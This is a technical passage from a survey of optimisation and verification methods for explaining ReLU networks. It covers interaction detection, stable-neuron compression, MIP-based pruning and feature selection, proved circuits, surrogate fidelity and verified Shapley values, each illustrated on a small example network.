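For one heart patient, the model predicts no disease. The MIP fixed five features: the type of chest pain, the resting electrocardiogram, angina during exercise, the slope of one section of the electrocardiogram, and thalassemia status. Deletion by sensitivity fixed eight. Refaeli and colleagues write that no set of four or fewer features would be enough, but their method proves this only for strongly sufficient sets.

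Adding every pair of features raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, and made no difference on Heart Disease. These gains are modest, although Refaeli and colleagues describe the models with pairs as much more accurate than purely additive ones.

Larger terms soon took too long to compute. On Bike Sharing, with sparse interactions, accuracy rose from 91.63% at order two to 91.80% at order three and 92.95% at order four, while the average time rose from 243 to 914 and then 3,501 seconds. At order four, a usable set was found for only 1,096 of 3,450 records within the hour allowed for each.

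### Scores from second derivatives

An older approach measures interactions with derivatives. As the steps from a to a′ and from b to b′ shrink, the second difference divided by the product of the steps approaches the mixed second derivative. In a ReLU network, this derivative is 0 inside every linear piece and may not exist on the boundaries between pieces, so it cannot detect interactions.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces each ReLU in the trained network with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(βt))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. Its method, Integrated Hessians, then adds up weighted second derivatives along the straight line from a baseline to the input. In the paper's XOR example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, a standard gradient method gives each feature the same importance at (0, 0) and (1, 1), whereas Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction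 at (1, 1) but not at (0, 0).

For the example network at (1, 1), this score approaches −(ln 2)/2, or about −0.35, as β grows. It has the same sign as the second difference of −2 but is much smaller in magnitude. The straight line never passes through (1, 0) or (0, 1), two of the four points that determine the second difference. With a finite β, the first neuron also appears to create an interaction near (0, 0), although it is exactly linear on the square.

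The choice of smoothing matters in practice too. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found that this replacement for ReLU produced noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers, and they used a different smooth function. *SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the network's output rather than its ReLUs and estimates the second derivatives from gradients of the original network.

These methods work on networks far too large for a MIP. Janizek and colleagues found that the language model DistilBERT had learned a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the sentence "this movie was not bad". A second network, which misread the sentence as negative, relied mostly on negative interactions such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

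### Interactions in unrestricted networks

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) shows that two features can interact only if both feed into a common hidden neuron. In an ordinary network, few trained weights are exactly 0, so this condition rules out very few pairs.

However, most of the possible interactions seem to be weak. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the measured interactions in language models are close to 0 and only a small fraction are large. Computing all of them exactly takes exponentially many runs of the network in the worst case. Methods such as ProxySPEX instead estimate interactions from a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) compares ProxySPEX with a newer method,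 ProxySHAP.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, averaged the second difference over contexts with a given number of other features present and the rest masked. In image, text and 3D models, interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the other features were present, and weak in between. The researchers attribute the weak interactions to the large number of different contexts, which makes the training signal less consistent. With 22 features, a pair has one context with no other features present and one with all 20, but 184,756 with exactly ten. These averages describe masked inputs and do not bound the interactions over a whole region.

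If only a few interactions matter, a sparse additive model may be able to replace an ordinary network. Refaeli and colleagues tested this with the method from *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022), which detects the strongest interactions in a trained network and fits an additive model with only those. No merged group had more than four features, and the MIP solved every test record. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease. The resulting sufficient sets are guaranteed for the additive model but not for the network it replaces.

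## Finding the inputs and neurons a network needs

Besides fitting a simpler model, we can shorten an explanation by keeping the network and looking for neurons and input features it doesn't need. A solver can search for these over every permitted input or only a few samples, with the trained weights either fixed or adjustable. These methods produce similar-looking lists but give different guarantees.

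### Neurons that never switch

Stable neurons make a network easier to solve and also allow exact compression, which makes the network smaller without changing its output on any of the inputs considered. A neuron that is always off outputs 0, so deleting it has no effect. A neuron that is always on is linear. If its weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on neurons in its layer, its output is the same combination of their outputs plus a constant, so it can be removed by adjusting the next layer's weights and biases. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the whole layer can be merged into the next one.

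In the example network, both neurons are always on when both inputs lie between 0.6 and 1. They have the same weights, so the second neuron's output is the first's minus 1. If n is the first neuron's output, the score is n − 2(n − 1) − 0.5 = 1.5 − n, which needs only one neuron. Because the whole layer is stable, that neuron can also be removed by writing the score as 1.5 − x1 − x2.

The direct way to find stable neurons is to solve two MIPs for each neuron, one for its highest pre-activation and one for its lowest. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021) find them all with a single MIP in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. Two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is unstable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off, so they first run the training data through the network and list the states that never occur, such as "neuron 5 on". The MIP then looks for an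 input that produces as many of these unseen states as possible. In the objective, each neuron never seen on contributes a variable p ≤ z, and each neuron never seen off contributes a variable q ≤ 1 − z, where z is the neuron's usual binary variable. Whenever the solver finds new states, the method drops them from the objective and continues the search. Once the solver proves that the maximum is 0, the remaining states are impossible, so their neurons are stable.

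Suppose both inputs of the example network lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the training data are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). At both points, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The solver might find (0.7, 0.7), which turns the second neuron on. No input in this range turns the first neuron off, so the next maximum is 0 and only the first neuron is stable.

Serra and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, with different penalties on the total size of the weights, and allowed three hours per network. The table gives averages for MNIST digits, with each pixel free to take any value from 0 to 1.

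| Hidden layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | none | 97.92% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| 2 of 100 | 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% | 3.5 s |
| 2 of 400 | none | 98.1% | 0% | 0% | 14.8 s |
| 2 of 400 | 0.00015 | 98.03% | 19% | 34% | 29 s |
| 2 of 800 | none | 98.21% | 0% | 0% | 37.6 s |
| 2 of 800 | 0.000075 | 98.23% | 12% | 22% | about 1,300 s |
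| 5 of 100 | none | 98.06% | 0% | 0% | about 2,000 s |
| 5 of 100 | 0.0002 | 98.1% | 18% | 32% | about 3,000 s |

In each of the last two rows, the averages leave out one of the five runs because it reached the time limit. The method removed nothing without a penalty, but with a moderate one it removed up to about a fifth of the neurons at similar accuracy. Serra and colleagues put the corresponding share of connections removed at around 40%, but their tables suggest about a third. On CIFAR-10, the share reached 56% without a loss of accuracy, and the method was typically 183 times as fast as an earlier one that checked neurons separately.

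An always-off neuron needs no explanation, because whatever pattern its weights seem to describe never affects an output. An always-on neuron only adds a linear term, so it cannot create a boundary between linear pieces or make features interact. But stability does not measure importance. Deleting the stable first neuron would ruin the example network, and an unstable neuron with a tiny output weight may hardly affect the score.

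Autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer, simplified most completely. Serra and colleagues found that, with the strongest penalty, three or four out of every five autoencoders had only stable neurons in their hidden layers. In a few, the output layer was stable too, so the whole network was a single linear function over all permitted images. Checking this took a second on average. The penalty at most doubled the training error in such cases.

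The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether the network needs it. Serra and colleagues compared their exact method with pruning the smallest weights first. At the same overall rate of removal, pruning by size would have kept 18% of the connections that the exact method removed. It would have removed some of these only after removing 99% of all connections.

Because these proofs cover every arrangement of pixels, a neuron that is off for all digits but on for some noisy image counts as unstable. Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the MIP and treating a neuron as stable if it stayed on or stayed off for all the training images. This labeled an average of 32% of neurons stable in digit classifiers and 41% in CIFAR-10 classifiers, and only about 1% of those changed state on the test images. The shortcut therefore seems nearly right for realistic images, but it doesn't guarantee that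 a neuron will stay stable on new ones. In the example above, it would have labeled the second neuron stable too, and deleting that neuron raises the score at (0.7, 0.7) from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Scores from ten images

A MIP can also work from sampled inputs. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho, 2020) gives every neuron a score s between 0 and 1. It changes the encoding so that an active neuron with pre-activation t and a positive upper bound u outputs t − (1 − s)u. A score of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and lower scores reduce it. Each sampled image has its own copy of the network's variables, but all copies share the same scores.

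The solver minimises

sparsity + λ · softmax,

where the first term grows with the neurons' scores and the second is a standard training loss, which is low when the correct class is well ahead. ElAraby and colleagues usually set λ to 5. The loss contains logarithms and exponentials, so this objective is not linear, though it is convex and their solver, Mosek, can handle it. They then delete every neuron whose score is below a threshold, between 0.1 and 0.3 in their main experiments.

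The loss uses the true labels, so if the network misclassifies a sampled image, the solver can lower some neurons' scores to correct the mistake. A high score therefore means that a neuron is useful for the task, which is slightly different from being responsible for what this network does.

Ideally, the program would keep as few neurons as possible while holding the loss below a fixed limit. That limit would be a nonlinear constraint, so ElAraby and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, replacing the limit with a penalty on the loss, weighted by λ. A larger λ keeps more neurons and preserves more accuracy, but choosing λ in advance does not guarantee that the loss stays below a given limit.

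In most experiments the sample was ten images, one per class. For comparison, ElAraby and colleagues deleted the same number of neurons at random from each layer.

| Data and network | Share removed | Accuracy before | Random removal | Removal by score | By score, then one round of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 | 42.9% | 97.9% | 77.1% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
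| Fashion-MNIST, hidden layers of 300, 100 | 68.0% | 87.7% | 35.3% | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 17.8% | 89.7% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 9.9% | 72.2% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 36.0% | 83.9% | 85.0% (retrained) | – | 85.3% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and LeNet-5 is a small image network. The scores are clearly informative in the first four rows. VGG-16 was too large for one MIP, so ElAraby and colleagues trained it layer by layer with small helper networks and solved a separate program for each. After retraining, removing parts of VGG-16 at random worked almost as well as using the scores, which suggests that retraining mattered more than the scores.

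An optimum computed over ten images is exact only for those ten. Suppose the sample for the example network consists of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second neuron outputs 0 at all three points, so the optimal solution gives it a score of 0. Deleting the neuron leaves every sampled prediction unchanged but changes the predicted class at (1, 1). A better solver would return the same answer, because the problem doesn't include (1, 1).

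ElAraby and colleagues acknowledge that using a subset of the data makes neurons look less critical than they are. Test accuracy varied little between 25 random samples, which is good evidence about similar images but doesn't bound the error on any one of them. Results were worse when they solved the program for each class separately and averaged the scores, which can easily give a low score to a neuron needed for only one digit. On MNIST with a threshold of 0.1, averaging by class removed 28% of LeNet-5 instead of 17%, and accuracy fell to 96.6% instead of 98.5%.

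### Pixels that raise a class score

Sufficient sets identify the inputs that determine one prediction. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist, 2023) looks for a small set of pixels to use for a whole task. For each class, a MIP finds the image with the highest score for that class among images with at most a given number of non-black pixels. Each pixel has a binary variable that must equal 1 if the pixel is not black, and a constraint limits the sum of these variables. The method combines the pixels chosen for all ten classes, and pixels chosen for earlier classes don't count toward the limit for later ones. Further constraints can spread the pixels evenly over a grid of blocks.

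These optima are for the given network, over every image with few enough lit pixels. But the method treats a black pixel as absent, even though black is a value the network uses. In the example network, the lowest score with at most one non-zero input is −0.5, at (0, 0), so the method would select no inputs for the negative class. Yet the smallest sufficient set at (0, 0) contains both inputs, because raising either one to 1 makes the class positive.

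Zhao and colleagues then trained new networks on only the selected pixels. The accuracies below are for networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. "Brightest" means the pixels with the highest average brightness, and "largest weights" means those with the largest total weight in the first layer.

| Data | Pixels | MIP | Random | Brightest | Largest weights | All 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
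| MNIST | 50 | 86.6% | 77.4% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 100 | 91.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 77.9% | 77.2% | 49.6% | 73.8% | 86.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 82.3% | 80.6% | 58.4% | 80.3% | 86.3% |

Each MIP took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. The MIP column shows the best of several settings, all with the spreading constraints. Without these constraints, 50 pixels gave at most 80.6% on MNIST and 77.2% on Fashion-MNIST, no better than the best simple method in each row. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from spreading the pixels out, and little from maximising the class scores.

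The new networks were also harder to fool. On MNIST, the smallest change per pixel needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong digit rose on average from 0.101 with all pixels to 0.161 with 50. This result applies to the new networks, since the original one still reads all 784 pixels.

### Refitting the first layer

*Optimisation-Based Feature Selection for Regression Neural Networks Towards Explainability* (Liapis, Tsoka and Papageorgiou, 2025) presents TRUST, which selects input features for networks that predict numbers. TRUST fixes the inputs at real records and makes the first layer's weights and biases variables in the MIP, while the later layers keep their trained weights. The products of weights and inputs stay linear because the inputs are constants. Each feature has a binary variable that forces all the feature's first-layer weights to 0 when it is left out, and a constraint sets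 how many features remain. The solver minimises the absolute prediction error.

To keep the program small, Liapis and colleagues group similar records and use one representative from each group. This cuts 1,203 training records about aircraft wing sections to roughly 104. They drop one feature, retrain the network on the rest and repeat until a single feature is left. Each new weight can have either sign and be up to twice the size of the old one. The solver has 60 seconds per step.

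They tested networks with one to three hidden layers of 10 neurons on eight datasets, with 15 random splits of each. They compared TRUST with random selection, first-layer weights, correlation with the output, and SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features. TRUST had the best average rank for every depth and error measure, with the clearest lead in networks with one hidden layer. The last features to remain were often the same at every depth, such as building height in the heating data and water content in the concrete data.

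These rankings describe the refitted networks. Suppose every record for the example network has x1 = x2. TRUST can drop x2 and double the weights on x1, which gives

ReLU(2·x1) − 2·ReLU(2·x1 − 1) − 0.5.

This matches the original score on every record without x2, although the original network uses both inputs equally. The two networks differ at (1, 0), where the original scores 0.5 and the refitted network scores −0.5. TRUST can show that a good predictor does not need a feature, which is useful when collecting data, but the network already in use may still depend on that feature.

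### Circuits with proofs

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task while the other components are held at fixed values, often 0. Most methods test this on a few inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the circuit's score for the correct class stays within a tolerance of the network's score for every input within a given distance of some chosen images.

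They join the network and the circuit at a shared input and use a verifier to bound the difference between the two scores. They then apply the deletion algorithm to the components, from the output backwards, with this proof as the test. The verifier is α,β-CROWN, with up to 45 seconds of branching per query, though a MIP with two linked copies could express the same question.

In the example network, suppose the circuit is the first neuron alone, with the second set to 0. The circuit and the full network give the same score at (0.5, 0.5), so the circuit passes a test at that point. If each input can move by up to 0.2, the scores differ by as much as 0.8, at (0.7, 0.7). The circuit then passes with a tolerance of 0.8 but fails with a tolerance of 0.5.

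Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four image networks, using three images at a time. The circuits consist of neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the other three. A filter detects a small pattern anywhere in an image. One of the networks, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The comparison method tests each circuit only on the three images themselves.

| Network | Components | Circuit size, tested | Share that hold nearby | Circuit size, proved | Time, proved |
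|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The proved circuits all hold for nearby inputs by construction, and they are only slightly larger. But testing three images is a weak baseline, and the neighbourhoods are small, with each MNIST pixel allowed to change by 0.01. With changes of 0.05, the proved circuits averaged 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they barely simplified the network. The MNIST tolerance of 2 units of class score also does not guarantee the same predicted class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, the circuits averaged 12 neurons.

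Holding the other components at 0 may put the network in a state that no input produces. Under a second guarantee, the image therefore stays fixed, and the removed components can take any values that a nearby input would give them. With this guarantee, the MNIST circuits averaged 17 neurons. On CIFAR-10, with a much stricter tolerance of 0.1, an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters remained, and each search took about 90 minutes.

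Deletion works less well for circuits than for sufficient sets, because adding a neuron to a circuit can make it stop meeting its guarantee, while fixing an extra feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. If two neurons always cancel each other out, removing either one changes the score but removing both does not, so deleting one at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once and two conditions hold. The removed components' values must come from a neighbourhood at least as large as the inputs' neighbourhood, and any mixture of values that the components can take separately must also be possible jointly.

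The condition on mixtures is hard to satisfy. Even the example network fails it near the centre of the square, where the first neuron can output 0.6 and the second can output 0.4, but no single input produces both. The proof that no group of a circuit's components is superfluous relies on this condition, but the proof that the circuit matches the network does not.

Under the same conditions, a smallest circuit is a smallest set that contains at least one component from every group whose removal breaks the match. This is the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets, applied to neurons instead of features. For 50 MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues checked groups of up to three neurons, then used RC2, a solver for logical constraints, to find the smallest set containing at least one neuron from each of those groups that broke the match. The size of this set is a lower limit on the size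 of any valid circuit, and some circuits found by deletion were exactly that size.

The proofs show which components reproduce a score, but not what those components do. Hadad and colleagues examined the components' function only informally. In one photograph of a bird, a filter found only in the proved circuit responded strongly to the area below the bird, which contained most of an adversarial change.

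## Surrogate models and their fidelity scores

A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short linear formula or a small decision tree, fitted to imitate a network's outputs. Unlike a circuit, which keeps some of the network's neurons, it replaces the whole network. People then read the surrogate instead of the network, so they need to know how closely the two agree.

### Measures of agreement

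For classifiers, the simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of inputs to which both models assign the same class. For scores, a common measure is the mean squared gap, the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where f is the network and g the surrogate. R² compares this gap with how much the network's score varies:

R² = 1 − (mean squared gap)/(variance of f).

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1. One that does only as well as always predicting the network's average score has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². Definitions of fidelity vary. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for example, defines it as an average loss, so lower values are better.

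All these measures are averages, so they depend on how often each input occurs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) therefore defines fidelity only for a stated distribution of inputs. The worst gap, the largest value of |g(x) − f(x)|, depends only on which inputs are possible.

Suppose every point in the example network's square is equally likely. Replacing x1 and x2 with 1 − x1 and 1 − x2 leaves the score unchanged, so the score has no overall upward or downward trend in either input. The linear surrogate with the smallest mean squared gap therefore gives both inputs a weight of 0 and always outputs the average score. On the lower piece, x1 + x2 averages 2/3, so the score averages 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The upper piece has the same average, so the surrogate outputs 1/6 everywhere.

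This constant has an R² of 0, but it agrees with the network's class on 75% of inputs, because 1/6 is positive and the positive band fills three quarters of the square. Its root-mean-square gap is about 0.24, and its largest gap is 2/3, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The surrogate makes both inputs look irrelevant, although both are needed to guarantee the class at (1, 0).

The next table adds two more surrogates. One always outputs 0. The other is a tree that splits each input at 0.5 and outputs the average score in each quarter of the square. That average is 0 in the bottom-left and top-right quarters and 1/3 in the other two.

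| Surrogate | Agreement rate | Typical gap | R² | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1/6 | 75% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Constant 0 | 75% | 0.29 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tree with four leaves | 75% | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three surrogates have the same agreement rate because they all predict the positive class everywhere, with a score of 0 counted as positive. The constant 0 has the worst R² but the smallest worst gap that a linear surrogate can have. The second difference over the four corners is −2 for the network and 0 for any linear formula, so the gap must be at least 0.5 at one or more corners.

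A surrogate's fidelity score depends on the inputs as much as on the measure. If all inputs come from the lower piece, the linear surrogate x1 + x2 − 0.5 has perfect fidelity. The constant surrogate 1/6 agrees with the network's class half the time if the inputs are only the four corners, each equally often.

### The worst gap as a MIP

A solver can find the largest gap between a network and a linear surrogate using the usual encoding of the network. The surrogate's output is linear in the inputs, so it adds no binary variables. One MIP maximises f(x) − g(x), another maximises g(x) − f(x), and the larger of the two maxima is the largest gap.

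For the constant 1/6, the second objective is 2/3 − x1 − x2 + 2y, where y is the second neuron's output. The earlier relaxation gives −0.5 as the network's lowest score, so this objective cannot exceed 2/3. The network reaches that value at (0, 0), so no branching is needed. The first objective has a maximum of only 1/3, which it reaches on the diagonal.

An ordinary decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, one per leaf, and outputs a constant in each. For each leaf, two MIPs can find the network's highest and lowest scores in the box, and comparing these with the leaf's constant gives the largest gap between the network and the tree in that box. In the bottom-left leaf of the example tree, the network's score ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the tree outputs 0, so the largest gap is 0.5.

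Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of comparison in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* under the name "maximum deviation". They compare a model with a reference model that people already trust, such as an established credit score, over a set meant to include every input the model could conceivably receive. For two decision trees, they need only compare the leaves that overlap. For an additive model and a tree, the problem splits into a separate search for each feature within each leaf. For large collections of trees, they compute bounds.

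Wei and colleagues treat the input with the largest gap as at least as informative as the gap itself. In one test, they compared a decision tree for approving mortgages with a newer additive model. The additive model's probability of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debts were too high for the tree but who had requested preapproval, which the additive model weighted heavily. An expert might prefer the tree's prediction for these applicants. The tree's probability exceeded the additive model's by the most within a varied group of applicants to whom the tree gave the same probability, 0.652, while the additive model distinguished between them sensibly. A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate both models, since either may be wrong.

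Wei and colleagues left neural networks to future work. They wrote that existing verifiers in effect compared one network with a constant, mostly in small neighbourhoods. A surrogate could help, because the gap between a network and a reference model is at most the sum of the gap between the network and the surrogate and the gap between the surrogate and the reference. The second gap is easy to compute if the surrogate is simple. The first is the surrogate's worst-case fidelity, and they knew of no explanation method that guaranteed it.

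Verifiers can now compare two linked models. The circuit proofs by Hadad and colleagues bound the gap between a network and a reduced version of it, but only near a few chosen images. A linear surrogate should be easier to handle than a circuit, since only the network needs binary variables. However, far fewer neurons are stable over the whole permitted input space than near a single image, so computing the exact worst-case gap over that space is probably feasible only for small networks.

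### Surrogates that always agree

Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that match the original model on a sample from "faithful" ones that match it on every input. The best-known faithful surrogates are "born-again trees", which Vidal and Schiffer introduced in 2020. Their algorithm turns a collection of trees that vote on each prediction into the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions everywhere. Finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given collection.

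Another method, by Emine and colleagues, shrinks the collection by removing trees and reweighting the rest. It first requires the smaller collection to agree with the original on a limited set of inputs. A solver then searches for an input on which the two disagree. If it finds one, the method adds that input to the set, refits the weights, and repeats the search. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the two collections agree everywhere.

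Ordinary trees can represent these collections exactly, because every test in them uses a single feature. A ReLU network's boundary is usually slanted, like the line x1 + x2 = 0.5 in the example network. Finitely many boxes with horizontal and vertical sides cannot form that line, so no ordinary tree matches the network's class everywhere. Only a tree that tests weighted sums, like RENTT's, can match it everywhere.

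Requiring agreement on fewer inputs makes the task easier. Vidal and Ferry describe recent methods that require agreement only on plausible inputs, or only where the original model is confident. This would also help with the example network. If the classes only have to match where the score is at least 0.1 away from 0, the tree is allowed to be wrong in a strip around each boundary line, and a staircase of boxes can fit inside that strip.

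### Surrogates around one input

LIME, the local method mentioned earlier, fits its linear surrogate to the network's outputs at sampled inputs z and gives more weight to those close to the original input. In the general form given by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in a paper on probabilistic linear explanations, such methods minimise

(1/m) Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − w·z)² + penalty(w),

where m is the number of samples, w contains the surrogate's coefficients, and the penalty discourages complicated surrogates. Covering a smaller region allows a better trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, according to Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*.

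Even a local average can hide large errors at the input that needs explaining. Burger trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 locations where the network's probability for the positive class was close to one half. He fitted a logistic surrogate, which converts a weighted sum to a probability, to 3,000 random points around each location and tested it on another 4,500. The last column of the table shows the fraction of the squared gap that the surrogate removes compared with a constant prediction, so 1 would be perfect.

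| Distance from the input | Share of test points | Mean squared gap | Improvement over a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The mean squared gap near the input is twice the overall figure, because most test points lie far away, where the surrogate fits better. At the chosen inputs, the two probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. All 50 inputs were next to the decision boundary, so the problem may be milder elsewhere, but people often want explanations for these borderline cases.

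Surrogates with similarly high fidelity can also have different coefficients. In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) trained on census records. Shuffling the values within the sampled records changed the feature with the largest coefficient in 16% to 20% of cases, while the mean squared gap stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Drawing a new sample alone changed the top feature in 8% of cases. LIME's own sampling changed it in 90% of cases but also raised the gap to 0.017, so the fidelity score reflected part of that difference.

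*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examined another limit of fidelity, that a surrogate can match the network without predicting the real outcome well. For medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched a small ReLU network with an R² of 0.92. The network predicted the actual costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the surrogate and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

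The insurance result may reflect that particular network as much as it reflects fidelity. If both linear models are least-squares fits and their scores come from the same records, the difference of 0.11 between them equals the part of the network's error that is linear in the features. In that case, a linear correction would have removed most of the network's total error of 0.13.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of incomes and tested it on the rest. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the top 10%. Its typical error in predicting prices was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.09 lower in the top group, so fidelity could not be used to tell which model predicted better. This is a problem when people take the surrogate as a description of house prices, but not when they use it to understand the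 network, since a good surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes.

### SHAP with proven bounds

SHAP gives each feature a number called its Shapley value. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. Let v(S) be the network's average score when the features in a set S keep their present values and the others take values from background data. Adding feature i to S changes this average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i averages this change over every order in which the features could be added:

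φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i.

For the example network at (1, 0), with background data spread evenly over the square, the average score is 1/6 with no feature fixed, 0 with either feature fixed alone, and 0.5 with both fixed. Fixing x1 first lowers the average by 1/6, while fixing it second raises the average by 1/2. The Shapley value of x1 is the mean of these two changes, 1/6, and x2 has the same Shapley value.

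The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so most tools estimate the Shapley values from a sample of sets. The most popular, KernelSHAP, does this by fitting a weighted linear model. As Koriche and colleagues point out, its weights are chosen to recover the Shapley values, not to make the linear model accurate near the input.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the exact Shapley values. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, uses branch and bound, but splits on whether a feature belongs to the set S instead of whether a neuron is on. Each branch contains all the sets that include certain features and exclude certain others. Bound propagation gives lower and upper limits on the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) that hold for all of these sets. A branch that fixes s features, r of them as included, has a 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r))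 share of the total weight. Summing the branches' limits, weighted by these shares, gives bounds on the Shapley value of feature i.

For x1 at (1, 0), the first branch contains both the empty set and {x2}, so its limits can be no tighter than −1/6 and 1/2. Splitting on x2 puts the two sets in separate branches, each with a share of 1/2, and the bounds meet at 1/6. In larger problems, the bounds can meet much earlier, because a branch needs no further splitting if the change is the same for every set in it.

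Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a digit into an 8-by-8 grid, which gives 2⁶⁴ possible sets of squares. VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of these sets. After 25 seconds, the bounds were already tight enough to show which squares mattered.

On tabular data, listing every set was faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 25 features within the ten-minute limit. For sonar data with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't reach 1%. It also failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of features.

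Exact values can also be used to test the estimators on larger problems. A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating it 100 times to measure the spread took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds. Boetius and colleagues also found that a newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the accuracy of another, TreeMSR, varied widely between datasets.

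A proof that a Shapley value is correct does not turn it into a guarantee about the prediction. Vidal and Ferry cite work showing that Shapley values can assign misleading importance to features, and that they depend heavily on how v is defined. The example network shows how far they can depart from sufficient sets, with inputs ranging over the full square:

| Input | Shapley values of x1 and x2 | Smallest sufficient set |
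|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/6 and 1/6 | both features |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1/6 and 1/6 | either feature alone |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0 and 0 | both features |

The score at (1/3, 1/3) equals the average of 1/6, so the Shapley values sum to 0, but lowering either feature to 0 makes the class negative. The values also depend on the background. If absent features are set to 0 instead of averaged over the square, the values at (1, 0) become 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, although raising x2 to 1 would change the class. An applicant therefore can't tell from a ranking by Shapley value which entries could change without affecting the decision.

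### Between an average and a guarantee

Averages have some advantages over worst cases. The constant 1/6 is off by more than 0.6 on only 0.4% of the square, near two corners. If no real input falls near those corners, the worst gap of 2/3 doesn't matter in practice. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their maximum can be too cautious for this reason, and that the sets they search may include impossible inputs.

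Averages can also be estimated for models of any size. With 1,000 random inputs, an estimated agreement rate of 75% is usually within three percentage points of the true rate, regardless of how many neurons the network has. An average error also limits how common large errors can be. A mean squared gap of 1/18 implies that the gap reaches 0.6 on at most about 15% of inputs, but it doesn't limit how large the gap is on those inputs.

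Koriche and colleagues combine a sampled average with two exact requirements. They turn the features into yes-or-no conditions, coded as 1 and −1, and their surrogate is a weighted sum of these conditions. The surrogate must have at most k non-zero weights and exactly match the model's output at the input x being explained. In their example, a loan has an interest rate of 8%, where a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

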